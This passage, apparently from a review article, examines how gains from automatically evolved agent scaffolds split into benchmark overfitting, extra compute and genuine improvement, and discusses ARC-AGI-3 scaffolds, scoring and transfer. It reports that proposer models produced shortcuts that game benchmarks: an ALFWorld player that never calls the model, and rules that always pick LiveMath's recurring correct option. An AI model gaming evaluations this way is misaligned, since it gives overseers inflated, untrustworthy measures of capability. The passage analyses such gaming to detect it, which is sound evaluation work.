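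In the seventh round, the proposer stopped altering the control loop and added about 80 lines of code that run before the model's first turn. They add the working directory, the files in the main folder, the installed languages and package managers, and the available memory to the prompt. An agent normally spends two to four turns finding this information. Lee and colleagues also searched the evolved code for strings copied from particular tasks. The snapshot looks likely to help elsewhere, but the size of the benefit is uncertain because the 1.7-point gain on Opus 4.6 amounts to one or two tasks out of the same 89 used to choose the edit.

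### Dividing a gain into three parts

Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, propose a way to work out where such a gain came from. It needs two extra scaffolds besides the base scaffold H₀ and the evolved scaffold H₁:

- **The compute-matched baseline, H₀ˢᶜᵃˡᵉ.** This is the base scaffold with as much computation per task as H₁ uses. If H₁ calls the model ten times as often, H₀ runs ten times on each task, and a majority vote or another rule suited to the task combines the answers. If H₁ uses no more computation than H₀, the baseline stays as it is.
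- **The neutralised scaffold, H₁ⁿᵉᵘᵗʳᵃˡ.** This is H₁ with the detected shortcuts disabled and everything else left in place.

With the model and tasks fixed, S(H) is the score of scaffold H, and the gain splits into:

T = S(H₀ˢᶜᵃˡᵉ) − S(H₀)

O = S(H₁) − S(H₁ⁿᵉᵘᵗʳᵃˡ)

G = S(H₁ⁿᵉᵘᵗʳᵃˡ) − S(H₀ˢᶜᵃˡᵉ)

S(H₁) − S(H₀) is the sum of T, O and G. T is the part that test-time scaling alone reproduces, O is the part due to detected overfitting, and G is the remainder.

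One of Ding and colleagues' SWE-bench results is easy to break down because its percentages convert into whole tasks. Evolving the scaffold around a small model, Qwen3-4B, raised the number of tasks solved in the search set by 13 out of 48 (27.1 points). The evolved scaffold included a rule that warned the model whenever its patch added 12 or more lines, deleted 8 or more, or repeated itself. The proposer had derived those limits from patches that succeeded or failed on the search set. With the rule disabled, the scaffold solved 3 fewer tasks, so O is 3/13, or 23%. The evolved scaffold also made 1.44 times as many model calls as the base scaffold. When the base scaffold had three attempts per task instead of two, it solved 3 more tasks, so T is also 23%. The other 7 tasks (54%) are G. Some of these came from a useful feature that alerts the model when an edit has changed nothing.

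An analysis agent looks for the shortcuts, and a human reviews both the compute matching and the list of what to disable. A mechanism counts as overfitting if it exploits a pattern specific to the benchmark or the search set. Examples include hard-coded answers, lookup tables and thresholds fitted to benchmark statistics.

O is a lower bound because the method removes only the shortcuts that it finds and can separate from useful code. Any other shortcut still contributes to the neutralised scaffold's score, which makes O too small and G too large by the same amount. Ding and colleagues therefore treat G as an upper bound on generalisable improvement.

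The bound on G also depends on T being right, and T can come out too high, which shrinks G. On one creative task, the evolved scaffold averaged 2.46 calls per item while the matched baseline ran three times, so the baseline had somewhat more computation than it should have. Scoring the baseline by pass@k can also make T too high, because it gives credit for a correct attempt that a user would still have to pick out.

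### Where the gains came from

Ding and colleagues applied the method to 25 settings, each a combination of an executor model, a benchmark and an evolution framework. The settings covered 11 executors from the Qwen and Claude families, four benchmarks and three frameworks. Meta-Harness rewrites scaffold code, SkillOpt edits only a document of written advice (a "skill"), and AHE (Agentic Harness Engineering) edits prompts, tools and memory. The search-set gain was statistically significant in 21 settings. In those 21, overfitting accounted for an average of 54% of the gain and test-time scaling for 14%. Together they made up more than half of the gain in 14 of the 21.

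Those averages hide how much depends on the benchmark. Averaging the settings within each one gives:

| Benchmark | Significant gains | Overfitting (O) | Test-time scaling (T) | Residual (G) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulator) | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath (multiple-choice research mathematics) | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE (producing many good and varied answers) | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
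| SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

ALFWorld and LiveMath supply 13 of the 21 settings. If each benchmark counted equally, overfitting would fall from 54% to 44% and test-time scaling would rise to 22%. The 54% therefore reflects this mix of benchmarks, two of which turned out to be easy to exploit, and shouldn't be taken as typical of scaffold evolution.

On CREATE, a scaffold can produce more answers by making more calls, and Meta-Harness's search produced one that makes 20 calls per item. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a compute-matched baseline recovered 49% of that scaffold's gain. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the baseline beat the evolved scaffold. SkillOpt, which can't add calls, produced no significant gain on CREATE. Gains from extra calls are real and may well carry over to new tasks, but anyone can get them without a search by paying to run the old scaffold more often.

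### ALFWorld and the scaffold that never calls its model

In ALFWorld, an agent moves through a simulated home by typing commands, with goals such as heating a tomato and putting it on a table. Meta-Harness reached 100% on the 50 search games with all five executor models. For the two smallest, Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen3.5-2B, it did so with scaffolds that play the games without calling the model. The scaffold for the 0.8B model grew from 66 lines of code to 503. It matches the goal against fixed templates, looks up the object's likely locations in a list covering 47 objects, and follows a stored recipe, such as using the microwave to heat something or the sink to clean it.

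A held-out test doesn't detect this. The program solved 93.3% of 120 new games, 75 of which belonged to task types absent from the search set. One of those types involves cooling an object, and the program already had a rule that sends such objects to the fridge. The proposer, Claude Opus 4.8, was shown no cooling games during the search. Ding and colleagues suspect that it had learned this well-known benchmark in training.

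Whether to call that overfitting depends on what the scaffold is for. A program that wins 93% of its ALFWorld games and costs almost nothing to run would be useful to someone who needed to play ALFWorld. But the score is worthless as evidence about Qwen3.5-0.8B, and the program would break in a simulator that phrased its goals differently. SkillOpt's milder version, a page of advice about microwaves and likely locations, is harder to classify. The analysis assigned 44% of its gain to overfitting, but much the same advice would help a person new to that simulated kitchen.

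### LiveMath and the option that is always right

LiveMath is short for LiveMathematicianBench, which He, Yu and colleagues built from theorems in newly published papers (*LiveMathematicianBench*, 2026). (Ding and colleagues cite a different paper for it, but *WikiSkill* (2026) lists the same split of questions under this name.) Each question has five options. He, Yu and colleagues worried that models could find the answer by plugging each option back into the question, so for some questions they replaced the correct option with a statement that one of the other options is true but a stronger result can be proven.

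This made those questions much harder for a model that doesn't use shortcuts. GPT-5.4 scored 30.6% on them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 17.6%, which is below the 20% expected from guessing. But the replacement option appears only where it is the right answer. Including it as a wrong option in other questions would have removed this shortcut.

The same sentence appears as an answer option in 21 of the 35 search questions, and all three frameworks found this shortcut. Meta-Harness wrote code that looks for the sentence and returns that option without calling the model. SkillOpt made it the default choice, and AHE added a rule about it to the prompt. Ding and colleagues counted all of AHE's 48.6-point gain as overfitting, even with Claude Opus 4.8, a strong executor. *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills* (2026) prints a skill from another evolution run that also gives this sentence as the usual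 correct choice.

The held-out test has 124 questions, and 53 of them contain the option. With Meta-Harness's scaffold, Qwen3.5-0.8B produced these results:

| Held-out questions | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| With the recurring option | 53 of 53 | 100% |
| Without it | 22 of 71 | 31% |
| All | 75 of 124 | 60% |

A scaffold that picked the recurring option whenever there was one, and otherwise guessed at random, would score about 54%, so most of the 60% could be reached without doing any mathematics.

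A second study shows what happens to the gain itself. Jin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, tested a skill that another method, Trace2Skill, had evolved for Qwen3.5-9B. The skill raised accuracy from 11.2% to 71.5% on the 53 questions with the option and lowered it from 52.7% to 43.7% on the other 71. Weighting the two changes by the number of questions gives the overall held-out gain:

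(53/124) × 60.3 + (71/124) × (−9.0) = 25.8 − 5.2 = 20.6 points

A team that looked only at the total would report a gain of more than 20 points on unseen questions, although the skill had made the model worse at ordinary ones. Drawing more test questions from the same source wouldn't help, because a random split puts the flaw in both halves at about the same rate. A shortcut therefore raises scores about as much on the held-out tasks as on the search set, and its transfer ratio is close to 1. To expose the shortcut, the evaluator has to suspect a particular feature and score the tasks with and without it separately, or use tasks built in another way. With Claude Sonnet 5, the same skill gained 6.6 points on the 53 questions and lost 4.9 on the 71. Weighted by the number of questions, these changes cancel almost exactly, so the total would have shown almost no effect.

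### What a validation set can fix

A common safeguard is to choose the final scaffold using tasks that the proposer hasn't studied. Ding and colleagues added this to Meta-Harness in 16 settings. They showed the proposer each scaffold's total score on a validation set but not the individual results, then ran the scaffold with the best validation score on the held-out test.

Choosing by validation score instead of search-set score raised the average held-out score by 8.5 points on SWE-bench and 8.0 on ALFWorld, but by only 0.8 on LiveMath, and lowered it slightly on CREATE. Validation helped in 10 of the 16 settings and hurt in 6. In 14 of the 16, the held-out gain was still smaller than the original search-set gain.

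A scaffold that got lucky on the search set or memorised its tasks will score lower on validation tasks. Luck and memorisation are the likelier problems on SWE-bench. But a shortcut that also works on the validation tasks will raise scores there too, and LiveMath's validation questions contain the same recurring option. *SkillOpt* (2026) uses one set of tasks to supply experience, a second to decide which edits to accept, and a third only for the final score. Its method still learned the LiveMath shortcut, and overfitting made up 88% of its gain on that benchmark.

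*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) goes further by drawing every batch of search tasks from five benchmarks in different fields, so each edit has to work on all five. That should filter out edits that help one benchmark but hurt another. It may not filter out a rule like LiveMath's, which is triggered by one particular sentence and does no harm on other benchmarks.

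### A large residual on SWE-bench

The picture looks much better on SWE-bench, where 90% of the average gain remains after subtracting the parts due to benchmark shortcuts and extra compute. Meta-Harness raised Qwen3.6-27B's score on the search set by 8.3 points and Qwen3-Coder-30B's by 12.5, and Ding and colleagues found no shortcuts or extra compute in either case. Yet on 50 held-out tasks, both evolved scaffolds scored below the base scaffold.

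Luck is probably a large part of the explanation. The search set had 48 tasks, so the gain for Qwen3.6-27B was four tasks. It passed Ding and colleagues' bootstrap test, which resamples the tasks at random. It could not have passed McNemar's exact test, which gives p = 0.125 even if four tasks improved and none got worse. Neither test corrects for selecting the scaffold as the best of many candidates. The formulas have no term for chance, so a lucky result with no visible shortcut is counted in G.

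G can also come from repairing a weak base scaffold, as in the OpenClaw comparison. Another executor, Qwen3-30B-A3B, gained 33.3 points with a residual of 94%. Its evolved scaffold catches cases where the software fails to read the model's commands. Jin and colleagues report an extreme case from SQuAD, a reading test that accepts only exact answers. An 18-word instruction to reply with the shortest matching phrase raised Qwen3.5-9B's score by 66.2 points in a minimal scaffold. The same instruction added 2.2 points in a scaffold that already enforced the answer format and returned errors.

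Outside ALFWorld, the held-out gain was smaller than the search-set gain in 13 of 15 settings, less than half as large in 8, and negative in 4. Attribution and held-out tests detect different failures. On ALFWorld and LiveMath, many scaffolds did well on held-out tasks while relying on shortcuts that only attribution detected. On SWE-bench, attribution flagged no problems in two scaffolds that did worse on new tasks.

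### Spending the same budget without evolution

Ding and colleagues match the computation that the finished scaffold uses on each task. They leave out the cost of the search, which may have run every task dozens of times. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, ask what else those runs could have bought. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the same 89 tasks, they gave each method five attempts per task. All methods started from a scaffold with nothing but a shell, and the evolution method was AHE. The table averages Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini:

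| Use of the budget | Final answer, no test results available | At least one of five attempts passes, test results available |
|---|---|---|
| One run only, for comparison | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five independent runs | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five successive revisions of the answer | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| One scaffold evolved across all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| A separate scaffold revised for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

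When the model had to choose the best of its five independent runs without test results, it still beat evolution by almost 5 points. When test results were available, five successive evolved scaffolds solved slightly fewer tasks than five attempts with the original scaffold. Wang and colleagues didn't count the compute used to write evolution's edits, so if anything the comparison favours evolution.

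They also report a larger gap, 82.0% against 69.7%, which they label pass@1. But the 82.0% is a pass@5 score, because they used the benchmark's own tests to pick the winning run out of five.

Comparing evolution with repeated runs at an equal budget on the same tasks leaves out one advantage of evolution. A good scaffold, once found, can be reused at no extra cost, whereas five runs per task cost five times as much on every future task. To test this, Wang and colleagues evolved a scaffold on 45 tasks, selected it on 10 and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score over the three models was 63.2% both before and after evolution, with individual changes of +1.2, 0.0 and −1.4 points. A test this small could miss a real gain of 4 or 5 points, but the results show no sign of one. Doubling the search budget for Opus 4.6 changed its result from a gain of 1.2 points to a loss of 0.3.

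When Wang and colleagues let the agent revise a scaffold for a single task, many of the edits recorded specific fixes, such as which version of a program to install or how one dataset separates its fields. A capable agent can often rediscover such facts within a run, and they don't help on other tasks. The researchers add that a better scaffold may improve little on Terminal-Bench, because current models need only a shell and a basic prompt for most of the tasks they can solve.

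Revising the scaffold did beat revising the answer in one setting. On five long strategy and adventure games from the EdgeBench benchmark, with 12 hours per game, it raised the average score of Claude Opus 4.8 from 48.3 to 54.7 and that of GPT-5.4 from 45.9 to 49.8. On the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, the relative gain was about 80%. The budgets there were equal in hours or in game moves, so the amount of computation may have differed. Each scaffold was also fitted to the one game on which it was scored. The agents were using their scaffolds to learn a game as they played it, which is useful but different from producing a scaffold that works on the next game.

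A few lines written by a person are a baseline that takes even less work to produce. Trace2Skill is meant to improve a short human-written skill, but in Jin and colleagues' tests its evolved version failed to beat the original on five of seven benchmarks. On LiveMath, where it did beat the original, the evolved skill was 2,603 words long and roughly tripled token use.

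## Testing on unseen tasks from the same benchmark: the case of ARC-AGI-3

Held-out questions did not reveal the LiveMath shortcut because they came from the same source as the search questions and had the same flaw. ARC-AGI-3 is meant to avoid this problem by using hidden tasks that differ from the public ones. At least two teams built scaffolds for the benchmark when only a few of its tasks were public, so their results on the other tasks give some idea of how much of a gain carries over to unseen tasks.

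### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that makes reasoning tests for AI (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't help. The player gets no explanation of the rules or the goal and has to discover them by experiment. In one game, for example, rewinding creates a ghost that repeats the player's earlier path and can hold a switch open. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

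The games use no words, numbers or cultural symbols. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered it for the benchmark only if at least two of them finished every level. The benchmark has 25 public games, 55 semi-private games for testing commercial models through their providers' servers, and 55 fully private games for a competition. The private games share few mechanics with the public ones.

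### Scoring a level

The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency, and it rewards finishing a level in few actions. If h is the human baseline and a is the number of actions the agent took, then:

level score = (h ÷ a)²

The baseline is the number of actions taken by the middle-ranked person among those who completed the level. Suppose that person needed 10 actions. An agent that takes 20 gets (10/20)² = 25%, and an agent that takes 100 gets 1%. An agent that takes 8 would get 156%, but the maximum score for a level is 115%. An agent that doesn't finish the level gets zero.

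Later levels count for more. In a six-level game the weights run from 1 to 6, so an agent that finishes only the first three levels, using as many actions as a human, gets (1 + 2 + 3)/21, or 29%. An agent that finishes all six levels using twice as many actions as a human gets 25%. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

Because of the squaring, a scaffold that halves the number of actions quadruples the score without solving any more levels. Only moves in the game count as actions, not reasoning, tool calls or simulations. A scaffold can therefore also raise the score by letting the model test its moves in code first, though this uses more computation.

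The scoring rules have also changed. At launch, according to the technology news site The Decoder, beating the human baseline earned no bonus. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rescored one early result under later rules, and the score rose from 36.1% to 39.0% with no change in the agent's play.

### Scaffolds built on three games

Before the launch in March 2026, the foundation hired researchers to build general scaffolds around three public games (ls20, ft09 and vc33). It then ran the scaffolds on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. A single frame has 4,096 cells, so a record of past frames soon fills a model's context window. One scaffold, from a team at Duke University, lets the model write Python code to search the record and extract what it needs.

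With this scaffold, an agent solved all three development games in about as many actions as people take. On a variant of another game, TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a scaffold and 97.1% with the Duke scaffold. On the game BP35, it scored 0% both with and without the scaffold.

The foundation drew two conclusions. The first is that models can read the grids and use the controls, and a single success like TR87 is enough to prove that. The second is that the performance of such scaffolds on seen games "does not translate to unseen environments". The two examples don't support this. TR87 is not one of the three development games, so the jump to 97.1% is itself a gain on an unseen game. (The Decoder called it a known environment, which doesn't match the foundation's list.)

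The scaffold succeeded on TR87 and failed on BP35, but two results from 22 unseen games are compatible with almost any average. If the scaffold had scored near 100% on 11 of the 22 and zero on the others, about half of its gain would have transferred. If it had succeeded only on TR87, about 4% of the gain would have transferred. In both cases the scores would be bimodal, with games either solved or failed outright.

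Another early scaffold allows a better estimate. Arcgentica, from the company Symbolica AI, has one model direct several others, and it too had solved the three games. Symbolica announced its result with Opus 4.6 on the full public set under the title "From 0% to 36% on day 1 of ARC-AGI-3". This is the result that Fox and colleagues rescored at 39.0%. Even if Arcgentica had scored 100% on the three familiar games, its average on the other 22 must have been at least:

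(25 × 39.0 − 3 × 100) ÷ 22 = 30.7%

If the base score was close to zero throughout, as Symbolica's title implies, the transfer ratio was about 0.3 or higher, so much of the gain carried over to new games, though much was also lost. This estimate assumes that Symbolica hadn't already worked with some of the other games, didn't adjust the scaffold on launch day and didn't pick the best of several runs. Fox and colleagues note that Symbolica stated no selection procedure.

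A similar scaffold with a stronger model later scored on BP35. PRO-LONG, the Duke team's next scaffold, averaged 97.4% over the 25 public games with Claude Fable 5, counting the better of up to two attempts at each game. With that average, it can have lost only 65 percentage points across all the games combined, so it must have scored at least about 35% on BP35. The games had been public for months by then, so this isn't a test of transfer. But it does suggest that the limits of Opus 4.6 contributed to the zero in March, and that it wasn't simply a result of fitting the scaffold to three other games.

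### Two kinds of overfitting

The foundation distinguishes two ways in which an agent can be overfitted to ARC-AGI-3.

**Task-specific overfitting** occurs when someone uses knowledge of the public games to train or design an agent and then tests it on those same games. To show how far this can go, the foundation released a "harness" that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves. The harness would be useless on a hidden game, so testing on hidden games detects this kind of overfitting.

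**Domain-specific overfitting** occurs when someone builds an agent to play ARC-AGI-3 games in general. The designer might train a model on thousands of similar games or fill the scaffold with strategies that suit the format. ARC Prize (2026) describes an example called Reki, which came second in the first milestone round of its competition in June. When Reki needs a fallback click, fixed rules steer it towards small, button-like shapes in rare colours. These rules could help on hidden games as much as on public ones, since both share a grid and controls, but they would be no use for repairing software.

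A scaffold with only task-specific overfitting would therefore have a transfer ratio near 0 on hidden games, while one with only domain-specific overfitting could have a ratio near 1 on those games and still fail on the next benchmark. One precaution is to start from a scaffold developed for something else. In *Continual Harness*, Karten describes running the public games with a scaffold previously tested on Pokémon Red and Emerald.

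To keep both kinds out of its official leaderboard, the foundation decided at launch to exclude tools, specially built scaffolds and scores from public games. Every model got the same short prompt, which told it only that it was playing a game and should win. Opus 4.6 had the best score on the semi-private set, at 0.50%.

The foundation defines domain-specific overfitting broadly. The definition includes hand-picking an agent's tools if that raises the score "without improving performance on any other domain". That last condition matters most, but a test confined to ARC-AGI-3 can't check it. For example, a feature that helps an agent remember a long game may well help it remember a long coding job.

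### Keeping the model's earlier reasoning

The official scaffold also had a weakness unrelated to puzzle games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the trouble to the way the scaffold handled memory. OpenAI was prompted to look at its own models' attempts by ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which reviewed 160 replays of those two models in the spring. They had scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the semi-private set.

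OpenAI's models generate hidden reasoning before they reply. The official scaffold deleted this reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind them, so it had to work out the game again at each step. The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, enough for only about 40 frames.

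OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the private reasoning from one action to the next and used compaction instead of dropping old messages. On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

The agent used about a sixth as many output tokens as before, so longer reasoning did not cause the gain. Faster play could explain some of it, since taking 41% fewer actions on the same levels would by itself nearly triple the score. But GPT-5.6 Sol also got further in one game, solving all six levels when no leaderboard model had got past the first. OpenAI did not publish separate scores for the two settings, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

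Neither setting contains anything about ARC-AGI-3, and ChatGPT and Codex already use both. Task-specific overfitting therefore probably doesn't explain the gain, even though OpenAI measured it on public games. But the gain came from fixing a weak base scaffold, as in the OpenClaw comparison, so a developer whose scaffold already keeps reasoning and compacts its history shouldn't expect the same gain.

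### Near-perfect scores on the public games

Other teams scored much higher on the public set. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a scaffold called Schema. It has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan moves. Schema scored 98.98% with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol.

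Reruns raised both figures. When a game scored below 80, Zeng and colleagues reran it with a stronger model or a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. With GPT-5.6 Sol, this selection accounts for some of the 82-point difference from the official scaffold on the same games, though probably only a small share. In PRO-LONG's runs with Fable 5, counting the better of two attempts instead of the average raised the score from 94.6% to 97.4%. Selection matters more for a model whose results vary widely between attempts. GPT-5.5 averaged 41.2% in PRO-LONG but reached 60.1% when Fox and colleagues took its best of five attempts at each game.

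NVIDIA (2026) announced that its AVO scaffold had raised Claude Opus 5 "from a 30% model baseline to 100%". The 100% was scored on public games, whereas the 30% appears to be the model's score on the semi-private set. If so, the 70-point difference cannot be attributed to the scaffold alone, because the tasks also changed.

It is unclear in which direction the change of tasks would distort the result. ARC Prize's launch report calls the public set "materially easier" than the private one, but its more recent *Official Testing Policy* describes the public set as harder than the semi-private one. With the official scaffold, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private games. This fits the launch report better, but scores from one model aren't enough to settle the question.

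The policy includes a check for overfitting. When ARC Prize verifies an outside team's agent, it accepts the new score only if the public and semi-private results are within 15 points of each other. A scaffold that scores 99% on the public games would therefore need at least 84% on the semi-private ones. The check is much weaker for low scores, since an agent with 14% on the public games and 0% on the semi-private ones would pass. It also can't detect domain-specific overfitting, which raises both scores.

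Newer models may also have been trained on the public games, or on discussions of them, since the games have been online since March. Rodionov (2026) gives this warning about his own very high public score in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*. The model he used came out after the games and he had not tested it on hidden ones, so he reads the result as "saturation of the public set only". The same caution applies to Schema and AVO.

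### Gains on hidden games

In September, ARC Prize began publishing results for two scaffolds side by side. The Standard scaffold is the same for every provider and carries forward the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter uses the provider's own memory features, including retained reasoning and compaction. By default, ARC Prize gives the models no code execution or other tools in its tests.

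ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports these scores on the semi-private set, with the cost of each run:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) | 59.8 |

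The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels, so the adapter's gain has to be measured between scores in the same row. ARC Prize ran each combination only once, but the gain is at least 35.9 points in all four rows, far more than chance would produce. Runs with the adapter also cost less in every row, because the agent needed fewer actions and so made fewer calls to the model.

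This is the strongest evidence from ARC-AGI-3 that a scaffold gain can hold on unseen tasks, because the scaffold designers had not seen the games or designed the features for them. But it doesn't give a transfer ratio, because the two sets of results use different models and different games. OpenAI measured its gain of 25.0 points with GPT-5.6 Sol on public games, and ARC Prize measured its gains with GPT-6 Astra on semi-private ones.

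The pattern continued in the results that the foundation released on December 4. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the Standard scaffold and 100% with a Provider Adapter. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% and 97.5%, so the benefit is not limited to OpenAI's models.

In the December competition, teams ran open models offline, on limited hardware, against hidden games. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. Its June entry, The Duck, had won the milestone round with a small model, Qwen 3.6 27B. ARC Prize likens its design to the Duke scaffold because the model plays by writing and running Python. The Duck's memory was cruder than compaction, since the scaffold dropped the oldest messages when the context filled up.

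If the December winner kept this design, a Duke-style scaffold did well on games that its builders had never seen, contrary to the foundation's conclusion in March. But Faisal doesn't describe the winning entry, and Tufa Labs had five months to change both the model and the scaffold. There is also no base-scaffold score to compare with the 72.56%, so it doesn't show how much the scaffold helped.

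Another entry's competition score is hard to attribute to its scaffold. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, reports 75.56% on the leaderboard that teams could see during the contest. His agent runs in Codex and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts, which remain available when the context window is replaced. But Frieder also compressed the model, sped up its output and, in one of the final submissions, used weights he had trained further with reinforcement learning. He attributes the result to many complementary choices rather than to any single component.

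Md Boktiar Mahbub Murad, who came third in the June round, told ARC Prize that his checks on public games didn't reliably predict his score on the leaderboard, which is based on hidden games.

### Memory or strategy

A scaffold can help an agent remember what happened or give it instructions for how to play. PRO-LONG makes it possible to separate the two, at least roughly. Fox and colleagues started with an ordinary coding agent, either Codex or Claude Code, which can run Python and keep its own notes. They added a prompt of about 30 lines and a log in which the scaffold records every action and the resulting board. The agent searches the log with code.

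On the public games, the log raised the average scores of Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 by 15.7 to 21.0 points over the same agent without it. Opus 4.6 was already available when the foundation published the full set, so memorised games can't explain its gain. With GPT-5.5, Fox and colleagues also varied the tools:

| Agent with GPT-5.5 | Score on the public games |
|---|---|
| No log, all tools | 24.0% |
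| Log, file reading only | 23.1% |
| Log, plus text search | 27.2% |
| Log, plus text search and Python | 38.3% |
| Log, all tools | 41.2% |

The agent did no better with a log it could only read than with all the tools and no log. The gain came from combining a complete record with code that could analyse it. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which examines runs in the same scaffold, offers a reason. An agent that writes a suspected rule as a script, rather than as an ordinary sentence, can run it against the recorded history to check whether the rule holds.

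The agent's own notes mattered much less once it had the log. When Fox and colleagues wiped its other files after every call, its score fell only from 41.2% to 40.7%. Without a log, wiping the agent's files lowered its score from 24.0% to 19.9%.

Detailed instructions on how to play added little to this. An earlier scaffold by Rodionov has a prompt of about 600 lines that tells the model to build and maintain a simulator of each game. With GPT-5.5, it scored 45.1%, 3.9 points more than PRO-LONG, but used 5.8 times as many tokens. The difference in scores could be due to chance, because Rodionov's score comes from one run per game and PRO-LONG's average has a margin of 3.5 points either way.

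The agent in PRO-LONG sometimes worked out the same strategy without being told. In a maze game where the player moves two blocks at once, it wrote a simulator, searched for routes of more than 50 moves and scored 100% in all five runs. Without the log, it averaged 34.2%. In NetHack, a long dungeon game with quite different rules, the log also raised GPT-5.6's average best score over five successive attempts from 13.5% to 24.5%.

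Competitors came to similar views about hand-built strategy. Tufa Labs found that its model played worse with tools built for the games than when it improvised. Murad's scaffold could generate several candidate moves and choose among them, but his best run had these features switched off. GPT-6 Astra then reached 98–99% on hidden games with only memory features. ARC Prize observed that the model wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking them, which is close to what Schema instructs a model to do. Astra is much stronger than GPT-5.5, so explicit strategy may still help weaker models.

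### What belongs in a model's score

The foundation originally held that a general intelligence should handle a new task unaided. It compared the model to a person who walks into a testing centre without a briefing, a strategy or any tools. Giving every model the same plain scaffold also keeps providers' engineering out of the comparison. The foundation expected the most general scaffold ideas to be built into the models eventually, and they would then count.

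OpenAI replies that no plain scaffold is neutral. Its models are trained to build on their earlier reasoning, and its products preserve that reasoning, so a test that deletes it measures a configuration few users encounter. OpenAI recommends relying on evaluations that use the same settings as its products. It has a commercial interest in that advice because it sells the service that provides those settings, but ARC Prize's tests on hidden games show that the settings matter a lot.

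The comparison with a person in a testing centre supports OpenAI's position on memory, because people can remember what they were thinking a minute ago without outside help. It supports the foundation's position on strategy, because the person isn't given 600 lines of advice on how to approach the games. There is therefore a good case for counting retained reasoning and compaction as part of the model's score, and a weaker case for counting Schema's instructions. A company that wanted the games solved would still have no reason to leave those instructions out.

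There is still a case for the Standard scaffold. It lets a model keep notes, so an agent that wrote down everything important would lose little when its reasoning disappeared. A low score therefore partly reflects poor note-taking, which is a weakness in work that passes between sessions or agents. The Provider Adapter also carries reasoning in a form that outsiders can't read, which makes it harder to check what the provider's software contributes.

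ARC Prize now treats the two scaffolds as measuring different things and labels every score with the scaffold used. When both models use the Standard scaffold, Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 81.2% to 70.3%. Astra appears to be ahead if its 100% with the Provider Adapter is compared with Claude's 81.2%, but those scores come from different scaffolds.

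## Testing on a different benchmark

Hidden games can't show whether a scaffold suits anything besides ARC-AGI-3, because they share a format with the public ones. Finding that out takes a second benchmark, and the test has five steps:

1. Develop the scaffold on one benchmark and measure its gain there on held-out tasks.
2. Freeze it. Nobody edits it, or chooses between candidate versions, after seeing results from the second benchmark.
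3. Check what the two benchmarks have in common, such as source repositories, types of task and grading conventions.
4. Run the base scaffold and the new one on the second benchmark several times, with the same model and limits.
5. Match the results task by task, and count both the failures that the new scaffold repairs and the successes that it breaks.

The last step matters because a scaffold can gain a net 3 points by fixing 3% of tasks and breaking none, or by fixing 13% and breaking 10%. A scaffold of the second kind is riskier to move again, since a slightly different mix of tasks could turn its gain into a loss.

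### Repairs and breakages

Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TransHarness*, ran this test with the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in mini-SWE-agent. They developed scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, and tested them on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long software engineering tasks. With three runs per task, there were 339 pairs of results. Their own method, also called TransHarness, produced these:

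| | New scaffold solves | New scaffold fails |
|---|---|---|
| Base scaffold solves | 215 | 33 |
| Base scaffold fails | 44 | 47 |

Let p be the success rate with the base scaffold (248 of 339, or 73.2%). The rescue rate r is the share of the base scaffold's failures that the new scaffold solves (44 of 91, or 48.4%). The regression rate q is the share of its successes that the new scaffold fails (33 of 248, or 13.3%). Repairs can come only from the fraction 1 − p that failed, and breakages only from the fraction p that succeeded, so:

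change in score = (1 − p)r − pq

Here that is 0.268 × 0.484 − 0.732 × 0.133, or 3.2 points. The change is positive only if:

q < r × (1 − p) ÷ p

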